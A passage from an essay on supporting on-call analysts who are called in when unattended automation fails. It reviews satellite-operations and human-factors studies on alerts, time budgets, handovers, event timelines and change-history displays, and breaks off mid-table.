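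There is less evidence for robustness than explanation of it. Mitchell writes that AutoPass managed a much wider range of passes than Genie without staff, but she gives no count to compare with Genie's 37. She also cites earlier experiments in which OFMspert matched operators' activity more than 90 per cent of the time, which could still leave several actions unmatched in a pass of dozens. Some mismatches will be harmless, since operators differ in how they work, but others may be the unusual situations for which the system has to call someone.

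Researchers have used the operator function model to design displays as well as automation. *Model-based displays for satellite ground control* explains how the model can control what appears on the screen in real time, so that operators get the information they need for their current activity. To serve an on-call analyst, such a model would also need to include the activity of finding out what has happened so far. An operator who has followed the pass from the start does not need to do this, so a designer who models only that operator's work could easily leave it out.

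### Controllers explain runs they did not watch

Eight certified SAMPEX controllers took part in the evaluation of AutoPass. The experimenters told them they were reviewing a replay of passes that might have taken place over the weekend under lights-out control. Each controller watched four automatically controlled passes under the two systems, Genie and AutoPass. Whenever a non-standard event occurred, the experimenter paused the replay and asked the controller to describe the situation, explain its cause, decide whether the automation was working correctly and, where relevant, suggest a fix.

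With AutoPass, the controllers were much more likely to explain what had failed and why the software had not prevented it, and to suggest a software change that would stop it from happening again. They could hardly ever do this with Genie. Mitchell calls these initial data and reports them without percentages or times, so we cannot tell from her account how large the advantage was.

The experimenters' questions separate kinds of understanding that an on-call analyst needs at different moments. In the storage tank example, the answers to the first two questions are that the level is falling and that the cause is the failing spare pump. The answer to the third is that the automation correctly switched to the spare when the feed pump tripped, but has no rule for what to do when the spare overheats. The analyst at home can save the tank if he can answer the first two questions. He needs the third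 to judge whether he can leave the rest of the plant in automatic control while he deals with the pump. The fourth question is how to fix the automation, and the answer, adding the missing rule, can wait until morning.

This experiment comes closer to on-call work than any in which participants monitored a live system, but it still differs from a real call. The controllers watched each replay up to the pause, so they saw events in order, whereas an on-call analyst normally starts from an alert and has to work backwards. The experimenter also picked out the moments that mattered, which a poor alarm might not do. Mitchell mentions no time limit, and the controllers did not have to send commands based on their explanations.

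There is also some doubt about what produced the improvement. AutoPass had a different architecture from Genie, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the display from the effect of the reasoning behind it. A team that wanted to copy the result would not know whether redesigning only the display would be enough. The researchers were also testing their own system against someone else's. However, SAMPEX staff had used Genie for years, so any effect of familiarity would probably have favoured Genie.

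Mitchell relates the findings to common complaints that aircraft automation is opaque, silent, and "strong but brittle". She considers AutoPass visible and inspectable. *Transparency* is how far an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Inspectability* is how far a person can examine the automation's rules, inputs and decisions after the fact. An operator who is monitoring depends mainly on transparency to follow the automation as it works. An on-call analyst needs inspectability just as much as transparency, because most of the decisions he has to understand were made before he arrived.

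### A display to keep operators engaged

Before it turned to lights-out control, the Georgia Tech group tried to improve monitoring. Its Interactive Monitoring and Control (IMaC) method is for designing displays for operators who mostly watch. Designers use the operator function model to specify what a display should do and how it should look, then apply principles of human-computer interaction to make monitoring more active.

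At Goddard, eight satellite operators trained on an IMaC display and a copy of their conventional one, then worked through eight scenarios on a simulator. Each scenario lasted about ten minutes and contained eight faults, a control procedure and some record-keeping. According to Mitchell, the operators performed consistently better with IMaC and made significantly fewer errors in the control procedures. They all preferred IMaC, and NASA added many of its features to the standard components from which new satellite teams build their displays. Mitchell also credits IMaC with reducing the number of operators needed from two to one.

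One sentence in her account contradicts the rest by reporting higher fault detection times and lower detection rates with IMaC, which would mean that operators found fewer faults and took longer to find them. The words "higher" and "lower" were almost certainly swapped by mistake. David Thurman, who developed the method with Mitchell, concluded in *The Interactive Monitoring and Control (IMAC) Design Methodology* (1997) that operators performed better with the IMaC interface than with the conventional one.

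However, the experiment provides little evidence about boredom. Faults occurred every 75 seconds on average (eight in ten minutes), whereas Bainbridge was concerned with people who watch for half an hour while almost nothing happens. IMaC may help busy operators notice faults without helping idle ones stay alert.

IMaC is meant to help a person notice a fault while the system is running, so the experimenters measured detection. For an on-call analyst, the alarm has already detected the fault, and a team that judged his display by detection times could miss that he did not understand the fault. The explanations that controllers gave in the AutoPass evaluation are a better measure of what he needs.

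### Retrieving past faults

The group's Fault Information Extraction and Investigation Tool (FIXIT) addressed a loss of experience among Goddard's controllers. Controllers had once stayed for as long as 25 years, but many now left within twelve months. Records of past anomalies were kept on paper, in date order, on clipboards in a separate room, so a controller had to know roughly when a fault had happened to find its record. As a result, many old faults looked new to the controllers on duty.

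FIXIT used *case-based reasoning*, in which a computer stores past problems with their solutions and retrieves those that resemble the current one. Each anomaly in the paper files became a case. The researchers grouped similar cases into broader classes so that a controller could recognise the general type of fault before looking for a particular instance. They used a model of the operators' work to decide which features of a case to index.

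To test FIXIT, the researchers formed eight two-person teams, each pairing a certified NASA controller with a partner who worked for the experimenters. Every team controlled a simulated satellite through eight scenarios, using FIXIT for four types of fault and conventional tools for four matching ones. Mitchell reports significant improvements with FIXIT on all six measures. The teams were quicker to detect anomalies, to recognise them as repeats or variants of earlier ones, and to decide on the right response. Their diagnoses and responses were also more accurate.

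These teams were controlling the satellite when each fault appeared, so any benefit to on-call analysts is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. An analyst at home is even further from the clipboards than a controller in the next room, and he has less time to search. He may also learn from a past case which measurements to look at first, which is valuable when he has hours of data he has never seen.

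An analyst shown a past case may accept it too readily. Google's engineers warned about the temptation to assume that a repeated alert has its usual cause, and a tool that brings up previous incidents could strengthen it. The faults in the FIXIT experiment resembled earlier anomalies closely enough for recognition to be the right strategy. A harder test would include faults that look familiar but have a new cause. Until someone runs one, a cautious designer would show the differences between the current fault and the retrieved case as well as the similarities.

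### Automation that operators can repair

FIXIT made past experience available to people. Mitchell points out that unattended automation could consult the same collection of cases and resolve some faults without calling anyone. The group's last project under the grant, Apprentice, was intended to let operators add to the automation's knowledge themselves, in three phases:

- In the *initial* phase, designers and experts build an operator function model for the satellite and check it against actual operations.
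- In the *verification* phase, Apprentice runs in the background while people control the satellite. It compares what they do with what the model predicts and stores each situation in which the two differ. The operators later replay these situations, work out the reason for the difference, and correct the model with graphical editors.
- In the *lights-out* phase, Apprentice controls the satellite by itself. When it meets a new problem, an on-call operator resolves the problem and then updates the model so that Apprentice can deal with it next time.

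In the third phase, the on-call analyst has to restore the system and also understand the failure well enough to write a general rule about it. Mitchell's claim that automation of this kind "will never fail the same way twice" would be true only if the analyst found the real cause, described it neither too narrowly nor too broadly, and did not interfere with another rule. Someone who has just been woken may well manage to restart a download and still write a bad rule, which is a reason to leave the editing until the next day and to test the new rule on stored runs before using it.

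When Mitchell wrote in August 1999, the group was still building a prototype of Apprentice for another NASA satellite, TRACE, and had not yet tested it. Apprentice is therefore only a proposal for how on-call work might improve automation.

### Current practice on the Heinrich Hertz satellite

The German communications satellite Heinrich Hertz, launched in July 2023, now runs much as Goddard had hoped. *Lights-Out* (Böcker, Biggins and Schmeing, 2025) describes a control centre staffed only during office hours from Monday to Friday. For about three-quarters of the week, the room is empty and the only people available are on call. The satellite is geostationary, so it stays above the same point on the equator and its ground stations can reach it at almost any time. An analyst can therefore look at live data as soon as he is called, whereas a SAMPEX operator might have had to wait for the next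 pass.

*Heinrich Hertz Lights Out Geostationary Operations* (Beer, Biggins and Moorhouse, 2025) describes several layers of protection that should keep most faults from reaching the on-call staff. The satellite first tries to correct a fault on board. If it can't, the ground software, Pleniter, can respond with an automated procedure within about 60 seconds. Pleniter uses a table of responses that the team derives from a *failure mode and effects analysis*, a systematic list of the ways each part could fail and the consequences. It notifies the on-call staff when an event needs a person or an automated response runs into an error.

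The satellite can go 48 hours without intervention, so a fault rarely threatens the whole mission. An analyst therefore has far more time than the engineers at Google, who may have minutes. Some faults still can't wait for the next working day, because five o'clock on Friday to eight o'clock on Monday is 63 hours, 15 hours over the 48-hour limit.

Outside office hours, Pleniter always sends a text message to at least two people. The message could be set up to name the measurement that is out of limits, but because the mission carries a military payload, it gives only the severity of the event. The analyst then logs in from home and sees a quick overview of the control centre. He can also open current and past data on displays like those he uses at work, but security rules prevent him from seeing restricted data.

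From home, the on-call analyst can see only unrestricted data and cannot send commands directly. He can request certain tasks that the team has defined in advance, which the planning software checks for conflicts before they run. Böcker and colleagues expect him to travel to the control centre if the alarm is genuine or if the data he can see are not enough to explain it, so his first assessment at home is mostly a decision about whether to go in. A display for that decision can be much simpler than one for diagnosing and repairing the fault, as long as it makes clear which data are missing. Otherwise, he may take the absence of a warning among the visible data as a sign that all is well.

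Past measurements also leave out what people and software were doing at the time. To fill this gap in its own lights-out operations, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2016) describes using a log called Überlog, in which controllers and the automation system record their actions as they happen. Engineers can read it in any web browser and receive emails about noteworthy events. An analyst with such a log can see at once whether a change in the data followed a command, and who or what sent it.

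Böcker and colleagues work for the company that supplied the ground software, and Beer and colleagues for the companies that supplied and operate the system. Their papers describe a design and do not report how many alerts the on-call staff receive, how many are false, how long an assessment takes or how often somebody has to drive in. They do report that, as one would expect from the Genie studies, the system responded to some anomalies in ways nobody had intended while the team was bringing the lights-out mode into service. The operations staff could correct these responses on the next working day because Pleniter lets operators change limits and responses within minutes, without waiting for a software engineer. Böcker and colleagues now regard such quick corrections as necessary for running the satellite safely without staff.

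## From the alert to the briefing

On-call analysts have no outgoing colleague to brief them, so they depend on the alert and the run record. Designers can help by making sure the alert arrives early enough and contains the right facts, and by building a display that provides as much as possible of the briefing a colleague would have given.

### How NASA's paging system calls an engineer

By 1998, Goddard had cut staffing on some of its small science satellites to weekday office hours. According to eWeek's *Lotus In Space* (2001), engineers then could not learn about a fault until the next working day. A satellite with a fault could enter safe mode, shutting down everything it did not need to stay in orbit, and collect no data until somebody corrected the problem. NASA planned the same hours for a new satellite, TRACE, and commissioned the Spacecraft Emergency Response System (SERS) to call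 engineers when they were outside the control room.

*The Spacecraft Emergency Response System (SERS) for Autonomous Mission Operations* (Breed, Chu and colleagues, 1998) describes SERS as independent of the ground system that controls the satellite. SERS collects reports from that system's components and applies rules, which staff can easily change, to determine whom to alert, if anyone. This separation is sensible because a failure in the control software doesn't necessarily stop SERS from paging staff.

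Fox, Fox and colleagues (2002), in *An Automated Tool to Enable the Distributed Operations of Air Force Satellites*, give the developers' account of the system. Together with eWeek's report, it shows how a fault reaches an engineer:

1. The satellite passes over a ground station and sends down data on its health. SERS checks the data once, after the pass.
2. If SERS finds a problem, it chooses a channel to suit the urgency. A low battery might produce only an email, while a sudden voltage surge would set off a pager.
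3. SERS selects people according to the type and severity of the problem, their skills, their availability and the devices they carry.
4. The engineer can reply from a two-way pager and open a web page that shows the satellite's status and the history of events and actions.
5. If the engineer cannot be reached, SERS calls a backup.
6. SERS fills in the incident report and sends it to the people who need it.

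For security reasons, the engineer cannot control the spacecraft from home and has to go to the control room to fix the fault.

An alert could take up to six minutes to go out. That was acceptable for NASA's science satellites, but the US Air Force wanted its crews to know about a fault almost at once. Fox and colleagues therefore built a prototype for the Air Force on top of SERS and demonstrated it with simulated events. In one scenario, a satellite's battery voltage went outside its limits and no known procedure applied. The software alerted the operator on duty and paged a satellite engineer, giving him the battery readings and ten minutes to respond. He deferred because he could not handle the fault, and the software then texted a backup engineer a web link. It also logged who had accepted the alert and who had deferred.

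The ten-minute limit was for answering the page. Fox and colleagues do not mention any estimate of how long the battery could last. With one, the engineer would have known how quickly he had to understand the fault. Their scenario was a scripted demonstration, so it shows that software can route an alert between people, but not that those people would assess the fault correctly.

At first, SERS sent alerts about almost everything. eWeek reports about 1,500 alerts in TRACE's first six months, or roughly eight a day. Only six of them, one in 250, required an engineer in the control room. The others may still have been valid, since an email about a low battery may be worth reading the next morning. But an engineer whose pager went off for many of them would have had good reason to stop hurrying. The staff gradually added filters to make the alerts more selective.

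### The time budget

A call is useful only if it leaves the analyst enough time to understand the fault. We can calculate how much he has:

assessment time = time from alert to limit − access time − action time

The limit is the point beyond which the damage is unacceptable. Access time is how long the analyst takes to wake, log in and open the display, and action time is how long the remedy takes once the analyst has chosen it.

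Suppose that on another night at the unstaffed plant, a storage tank starts to leak at 01:10. The automatic controller hides the leak by speeding up the pump that feeds the tank, so the level stays at 80 per cent. The leak grows, and at 03:40 the pump reaches its maximum speed and an alarm pages the analyst. From then on, the level falls by one percentage point a minute. It must not go below 30 per cent, which it will reach at 04:30, 50 minutes after the alarm. Access takes 12 minutes and the remedy takes 10:

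50 − 12 − 10 = 28 minutes

The analyst therefore opens the display at 03:52 and has 28 minutes, until 04:20, to choose an action. The operators Bainbridge described spent about that long just getting a feel for a plant before taking over. The schedule also leaves no time to try again if the first remedy fails.

Delays in reaching him reduce this time. If the page took six minutes to go out, as it could with SERS, he would have 22 minutes. If the plant first called a colleague and waited ten minutes for an answer, he would have 18. With both delays, he would have only 12.

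The budget also shows why an alarm that works for an operator can be useless to an analyst. Suppose the plant had no alarm on the pump and relied on a low-level alarm at 50 per cent, which would sound at 04:10. An operator at the console would have ten minutes to assess the fault and ten to correct it. The analyst needs 22 minutes for access and action alone, so he would be two minutes too late even if he spent no time reading. Any level alarm set at 52 per cent or below leaves him no time to assess the fault. An organisation that sends its night staff home should therefore recalculate its alarm limits.

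The deadline can also move. If the analyst halved the rate of fall by reducing demand on the tank at 04:00, when the level is 60 per cent, the tank would reach its limit at 05:00 instead of 04:30. A growing leak would make the deadline earlier, so the display has to keep updating its forecast of the level. The practised delaying actions that Bainbridge describes give analysts time to find the cause, provided that they know enough to choose a safe action.

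### Calls that come too early or too late

A page at 03:00, when the pump was already running much faster than usual, would have left 68 minutes for assessment. However, high demand can also make a pump speed up, so paging someone every time would sometimes wake people when nothing is wrong.

Managers have long faced this difficulty. *Management by exception* means reporting to a supervisor only when work departs from the plan. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace the idea to 1911, when the American engineer Frederick Taylor wanted an assistant to go through summary reports and point out unusually good and bad results before the manager saw them. When researchers applied the idea to automated systems in the 1970s, a computer took over the assistant's job.

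Dekker and Woods distinguish anomalies from exceptions, which is useful for deciding what should trigger a page. An *anomaly* is a departure from expected behaviour in the process. An *exception* is a judgement that whoever is handling the anomaly cannot cope with it, or soon won't be able to. The anomaly in the tank begins at 01:10, when the leak starts. The controller copes for two and a half hours, and the exception develops as the pump approaches its maximum speed. It is easy to program an alarm for a measurement that crosses a threshold, but much harder to program the judgement that a controller is about to reach its limit.

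The two researchers studied this judgement in a proposed air traffic control system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. Since no such system existed, they taught its rules to four experienced controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, then asked the group to resolve invented incidents together. In one incident, an aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic lost its radio just after reporting that it was starting to climb. Nobody could tell its altitude, or whether it would land nearby or continue to its home base.

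One controller proposed taking direct control of all the incoming aircraft at once, which another said would be "a mad scramble". Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre would swamp the controller with messages. Controlling only the leading aircraft might make matters worse, because those behind would still be choosing their own routes. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another pointed out that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays.

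Dekker and Woods conclude that a controller supervising automation is in a double bind. An early intervention has to cover many aircraft, because nobody yet knows which ones the problem will affect, and it is hard to justify because the trouble may never develop. A late intervention can cover fewer aircraft, but the controller has already used time on assessment and must take detailed control while the situation is deteriorating. Dekker and Woods doubt that experience will solve the problem. After a close call, people intervene earlier, but an early intervention leaves no evidence of whether it was needed, so they may drift back to intervening late.

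This evidence comes from discussions over static radar pictures, with no hard time limit. It is good evidence about the choices such a system would force on people, but it cannot show how often they would choose badly. The controllers also had the traffic in front of them from the start, whereas access time delays every intervention by an on-call analyst. Late calls are therefore likely to be an even greater problem for analysts.

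Late handovers already occur in oil refineries. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) describes optimising software that keeps a refinery close to its limits, where it is most profitable. The software is either fully on or fully off. When something goes wrong, the staff usually switch it off and take over everything at once. By then, the plant may have very little margin left.

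Dekker and Woods recommend automation that continuously reports how hard it is working to keep the process on target, so that a supervisor can investigate before control fails. For the tank, this would mean reporting the rise in pump speed from 01:10 onwards. Their advice assumes that a supervisor is there to notice. For an on-call analyst, a designer could have the automation send more urgent messages as its effort rises, much as SERS chose between email and pager. An email at 02:00 would not wake the analyst, but he would find it when he logged in and learn that the trouble had started long before the alarm. Somebody must still decide when an email should become a page, so the dilemma remains, but early notice does less harm if it doesn't wake anyone.

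### Alarm floods

One fault can disturb many measurements, each with its own alarm. Krebsbach and Musliner visited more than five refineries and observed operations for over a week. The central processing unit of a typical refinery has about a thousand sensor readings. Minor incidents often set off dozens of alarms, while major ones could cause an *alarm flood*, in which hundreds sounded within a few seconds. Operators then faced scrolling lists of messages, panels full of red lights and blaring klaxons, and the overload often led them to wrong diagnoses and inappropriate actions. The paper reports anecdotes and does not count the floods or the mistakes, so it does not show how often a flood misleads people.

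A flood of alarms could be even harder to handle through a phone. If every alarm sends its own message, the analyst may wake to hundreds of messages. If only the first alarm sends one, it may point him to the wrong equipment. Alarms sound in the order that measurements cross their limits, and a sensitive instrument far from the fault may react before a less sensitive one near the fault.

Software can group alarms that begin close together into a single incident and send one message about it. The display should still list every alarm with its exact time, because two unrelated faults can start together and the analyst must be able to tell them apart. Including the number of alarms in the message also helps, since two hundred alarms in ten seconds suggest a different kind of problem than a single alarm does.

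A single measurement can also produce a stream of alerts if it hovers around its limit. Fox and colleagues note that SERS users never had this problem, because the software checked the data only once after each pass and so sent only one alert. The Air Force version would have to analyse data continuously, so it would need a rule for how often to repeat an alert. Fox and colleagues did not settle on a frequency, but suggested that operators might need more frequent alerts than engineers. An analyst who has already accepted a call probably needs another message only if a change would alter his decision, such as the tank starting to empty twice as fast.

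### What the first message must carry

An analyst can learn from a message of a few dozen words how quickly to move and where to look first, but the message is too short to serve as a briefing. Fox and colleagues argue that a bare notification is not enough, and that designers must choose the contents carefully to avoid overloading the reader.

The message should start with the trigger, its value and the time. "Feed pump at maximum speed since 03:40" is much more useful than "tank 3 fault", because it suggests the controller has been compensating for something.

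The analyst also needs to know what the automation is doing in the meantime, since it may be making the fault worse. Krebsbach and Musliner describe a refinery controller that kept a reaction at the right temperature by adding hot catalyst whenever it cooled. Once, a blower failed and the reaction lost half of its air, which also cooled it. The controller had no information about the air supply, so it would have added more catalyst and cooled the reaction further. The official procedure was to give the controller a false, abnormally low target temperature so that it would not add catalyst. An analyst who did not know that the controller was still active could spend all the available time assessing the fault while the controller made the plant less safe.

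The software should show the analyst how much time remains before the process reaches its limit, so he can decide whether he has time to drive in or must act from home. It should separately show the deadline for answering the page. At 03:40, however, the tank level has only just begun to fall, so the software may need several minutes of readings before it can estimate the rate. It should send the first message without waiting and add the time remaining while the analyst is logging in.

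Finally, the analyst needs to know who else is working on the fault. If two people receive the same page, each may leave the fault to the other, or both may act and undo each other's work. The Air Force prototype's log of who had accepted and who had deferred solves most of this problem if the analyst can see it.

The first message for the tank might read: "Tank 3 feed pump at max speed since 03:40. Level 80%, limit 30%. Controller still pumping, can't hold level. J. Khan paged too, no reply yet." That is about 140 characters, within the 100 to 200 that Fox and colleagues give for a text message in 2002. Four minutes later, a second message could add that the level is 76%, is falling one point a minute and will reach its limit at about 04:30.

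Security concerns can keep some of this information out of an alert. Fox and colleagues warn that text messages were not encrypted, and the Heinrich Hertz team includes only the event's severity in its messages. A message could probably still include the deadline for acting and whether a colleague has accepted the call, because neither reveals much about the system.

### What shuttle controllers told each other

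Once the analyst has answered the message, he needs to learn what else has happened. Patterson and Woods observed sixteen shuttle handovers, which show what people tell each other when they give this kind of briefing in person. The handovers took place during STS-76. NASA's *STS-76 Mission Summary* records a leak during ascent in the hydraulic system powered by auxiliary power unit 3, almost certainly the leak in Woods and Patterson's example. The leak stopped after the crew shut the system down in orbit, and managers let the mission run to its full length. Each new shift therefore had to learn about a fault that was under control but still affected the plans for landing.

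*Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) adds that five people took part in the handovers studied, over 67 hours of observation, and that a typical update lasted about ten minutes. The incoming controller for the mechanical systems heard from the person he was replacing and from three incoming support staff, then briefed the incoming flight director. The outgoing shift listened throughout and could correct any misunderstanding immediately.

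The updates covered much more than the readings, and always included the outgoing team's position on possible changes to the plan. For instance, one outgoing controller thought the leaking unit should stay off during the return to Earth so that the shuttle would not rely on a system that might fail. His replacement needed to know this to defend the recommendation if somebody reopened the question. The value of such information is easy to miss because it describes a decision people may have to make later and does not correspond to any measurement.

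The incoming controllers asked 75 questions. They used most of them to open the update, raise a new topic, get details or check that they had understood. They used eight to test whether the outgoing controller might be wrong, for example "Do you know that for sure?" Newcomers have an advantage in asking such questions, since earlier research had found that a fresh perspective helps people notice when a team has settled on a wrong explanation. An on-call analyst should have the same advantage, but may lose it if the display shows the automation's diagnosis before the evidence.

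These updates could be short because the controllers had already followed the mission off duty and read the logs. The news that a leak's rate has not changed is immediately useful only to someone who already knows where the leak is, when it started and what the team has tried. An analyst who has been asleep would therefore need a longer briefing than the shuttle controllers' ten minutes, and he has only 28 minutes for the whole assessment.

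The study also identified seven possible consequences of an update that a person never received, forgot or misunderstood. They range from having a mistaken picture of the system to dropping work the team had agreed to do. The list comes from observed handovers, not from an experiment that withheld information, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

### Handover strategies in four settings

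Patterson and colleagues then compared 21 handover strategies across shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, a US railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They found 19 of the strategies in at least one setting, counting those used only when someone thought them necessary. All the updates they observed were face-to-face conversations. Nobody read information back to confirm it or covered the topics in the same order every time. The researchers did not measure how well any strategy worked, so this does not show that those two practices are useless. They also relied on notes that observers had mostly made for other purposes.

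Several strategies depend on another person being present. In mission control, the overlap between shifts let the outgoing controller correct a replacement's mistakes. Shuttle controllers and ambulance dispatchers could also overhear one another's updates and notice when an account differed from their own. In all four settings, staff finished short critical activities before transferring responsibility. Shuttle staff once delayed a handover for several hours because they had not yet diagnosed a fault in the auxiliary power unit. Automation that has reached its limit usually cannot wait like this, but it can keep doing what it still does safely until the analyst explicitly takes over.

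Other strategies rely on records and displays. Incoming staff looked at the current status and read recent log entries, and shuttle controllers wrote a paragraph summarising their shift. Staff said that, when necessary, they also reviewed changes that software had picked out from the sensor data, but the observers never saw this in any of the four settings. The people who are best at handovers therefore provide little evidence of how well this last strategy works, even though an on-call analyst without a colleague would have to depend on it more than any other.

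A display can shorten a conversation, as the map did at the ambulance centre. The map showed where each ambulance was, so dispatchers did not normally mention locations. They talked about exceptions, such as a vehicle whose position was wrong on the map or one with a broken stretcher. They still needed a colleague to tell them when the map was wrong.

### When no colleague can brief the analyst

The seven consequences of a failed update serve as a checklist for a display that has to brief someone on its own. In the table below, the first column comes from Patterson and colleagues, and the other two are inferences that apply their findings to the tank.

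| Consequence of a failed update | What could happen at the tank | What the display should supply |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong or incomplete picture of the system** | The analyst blames the pump because the alarm named it | Level, pump speed and flows side by side |
| **Unaware of significant events** | He thinks the trouble began at 03:40 | Changes since normal running, including those that set off no alarm |
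| **Unprepared for the effects of earlier events** | The pump fails after hours at high speed | Equipment that has been working unusually hard |
| **Failure to anticipate** | He starts a 10-minute remedy at 04:25 | The time left and the latest moment to act |
| **Missing knowledge needed for a task** | He tries to use a valve that is out of service | Current restrictions and the relevant procedure |
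| **Dropped or repeated work** | He repeats a check that Khan has already made | Actions so far, with names, times and results |
| **Unjustified change of plan** | He reopens a line that the day shift closed on purpose | Standing decisions and the reasons for them |

The row about significant events matters most for the tank, because the alarm does not show that the leak started two and a half hours earlier. A timeline of the night would show this at a glance. The row about standing decisions is the hardest to fill, since no sensor records why somebody closed a line. The day shift has to write down the reason before going home, as the shuttle controllers did in their summaries.

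The display should also show how certain each item is, because the analyst cannot ask it "Do you know that for sure?" A measured level, an estimated leak rate and a cause inferred by the automation need different labels. When the cause is unknown, the display should show this explicitly. A shuttle controller gave a warning by admitting that nobody knew the cause, but a blank space in a list of readings could equally mean that nothing has happened.

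Patterson and colleagues suggested in 2004 that automated logs could supplement a briefing between people but should not replace it, because the logs of the time could not highlight significant changes, unexpected events, unusual plans or urgent priorities. Better software may overcome part of this objection, but it can work only with recorded information. A colleague may remember an odd noise, doubt a sensor with no recorded failures, or notice from a question that the analyst has misunderstood something. The display should therefore include the name and phone number of whoever last worked on the equipment, so the analyst can ask about anything the record does not explain.

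Part of the briefing can also take place before anything goes wrong. Mission control had two people on call each day, each for twelve hours, and required both to have a daily 15-minute update. In a similar update at the end of the afternoon, the tank analyst could learn how fast the pump normally runs and which valves are out of service, so he would not have to look these up during his 28 minutes. He would still have to learn about the leak itself after it began at 01:10.

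## Showing what happened during the run

When the tank analyst logs in at 03:52, the easiest record to show him is the plant's message log, which lists in chronological order everything the equipment and software reported. He can use it to check exactly when an alarm sounded or who sent a command. But it is a poor way to understand a run, because the evidence of a cause is scattered through the log, an event that failed to happen has no entry, and a fault may not show while the automation compensates for it.

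### What a message log leaves out

The log records at 03:40 that the feed pump has reached its maximum speed. The leak that caused this began at 01:10, and the log between those times is filled with messages about filters, backups and other tanks. Listing messages in time order scatters related ones among unrelated ones.

The log may contain no line about the leak, since no instrument measures it. The only early evidence is the controller's corrections to the pump speed. If the controller makes one correction a second and the log records them all, there are 9,000 lines between 01:10 and 03:40, each describing a change too small to notice. If the log omits them, it shows nothing unusual until the alarm.

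A missing event is even harder to find. Suppose the plant tests the tank's drain valve every night at 02:00, and tonight the test did not run. The missed test produced no message, so the analyst would notice only if he knew about the test and looked for it. Software can check for missing events if it has a list of expected events, much as AutoPass compared the commands it had sent with those the spacecraft had received.

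Finding out what happened from a log can take a lot of work. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) interrupted students who were supervising four simulated unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones). On returning, students who had only the message history had to pick the new event out of the other messages, then compare its timestamp with the mission clock to work out how recent it was.

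Live control-room screens typically show the latest readings on a diagram of the plant, so operators have to remember the earlier ones. *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems* (Smallman and Cook, 2013) describes how operators compensate by keeping their own records. Some in the nuclear industry print copies of their screens and write down readings to see how they change. Experts on military drones reported noting starting values to compare with later ones. An on-call analyst who was at home during the run has no such records to compare with the current readings.

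### Event timelines

An event timeline places events along a time axis, with a row for each kind of information. For an on-call analyst, it should align each command with the response the command was meant to produce. The timeline below shows the night's events at the tank. The pump speeds are invented, and for simplicity the pump's flow is proportional to its speed.

| | 01:00 | 01:10 | 01:40 | 02:20 | 03:00 | 03:40 | 03:52 |
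|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Response: tank level (% full)** | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 68 |
| **Command: pump speed (% of maximum)** | 60 | 60 | 63 | 72 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| **Flow drawn by the plant (% of pump's full flow)** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Flow in minus flow drawn** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 24 | 40 | 40 |
| **Alarms** | – | – | – | – | – | Pump at maximum | – |

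The tank looks healthy from its level alone until the alarm, but the pump speed starts to rise at 01:10, 150 minutes before the alarm. The third row rules out higher demand from the plant as the cause. When the level is steady, as much liquid leaves the tank as enters it, so at 03:00 liquid equal to 24 per cent of the pump's full flow was leaving by an unmeasured route.

This pattern suggests a leak, but a worn pump that delivers less at each speed or a faulty flow meter would produce the same rows. The timeline gives the analyst a short list of explanations to check.

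Software could build such a timeline in four steps:

1. It collects the commands (including the automation's own), measurements, alarms and notes, and corrects for differences between the clocks that timed them.
2. It pairs each command with the expected response and the time allowed for it. A command to open a valve, for example, should change the valve's measured position within a few seconds.
3. It selects the pairs in which the response was late, weak or absent. It also selects any command that had to keep growing to produce the same response, as the pump speed did.
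4. It draws the selected pairs on one time axis and marks an empty space where a response is missing.

A timeline can mislead because people tend to assume that the earlier of two neighbouring events caused the later one. If the software fails to correct a clock that is two minutes fast, a response may appear before its command. Step 2 also depends on someone describing the expected response in advance, so a command's unexpected side effects may not appear.

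A vessel can also hold a steady position while its automatic controller has difficulty keeping it there. In dynamic positioning, a computer holds a vessel in place by adjusting its thrusters. Two experienced operators interviewed for *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) said they look for changes in key readings. A change in thruster power, for instance, can mean that a thruster is not working properly.

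### Change-history tables

A *change-history display* lists or draws the significant changes over a period for viewers who may have missed them. The best-tested example is CHEX (Change History EXplicit), which Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John developed for people watching a busy airspace. CHEX lists changes in a table, where each row gives the time, the aircraft's number and a brief description. Selecting a row highlights that aircraft on the map, along with any other changes it has made.

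The software selects changes using simple rules. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, call these rules "trip wires" and suggest deriving them from an analysis of the user's task. A rule for the tank might add a row when the pump runs ten points faster than normal for the current demand. With the speeds above, this would happen at about 02:10, an hour after the leak began. The analyst could then think the change started at 02:10. For a gradual change, each row should therefore give both the time the change started and the time it triggered the rule, as in "Pump speed rising since about 01:10, passed 70% at 02:10."

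*Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) summarises a first experiment in which undergraduates watched 13 or 40 simulated aircraft and reported the most threatening changes, both while watching and after a minute of mental arithmetic. With only a map of the current situation, they correctly identified 34 per cent of the critical changes. They did better with a plain table of changes, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft didn't help further. CHEX worked best, improving identification speed on the crowded map by 80 per cent over the map alone and by 40 per cent over the circles. St. John and Smallman's 2006 paper reports that people needed 29 per cent more time with the circles than with CHEX. CHEX was faster in both reports, but the size of its advantage is less certain.

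The second experiment, reported in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005), compared CHEX with replay. It randomly assigned 35 people to five displays. Each person watched about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, which averaged 36 significant changes each. The screen went blank five times per scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. Participants had to report which aircraft had changed and what had changed about it.

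| Display | Help with finding changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Map alone** | None | About 60% of changes reported |
| **Replay** | The missed period at 20 times normal speed | About 60% reported |
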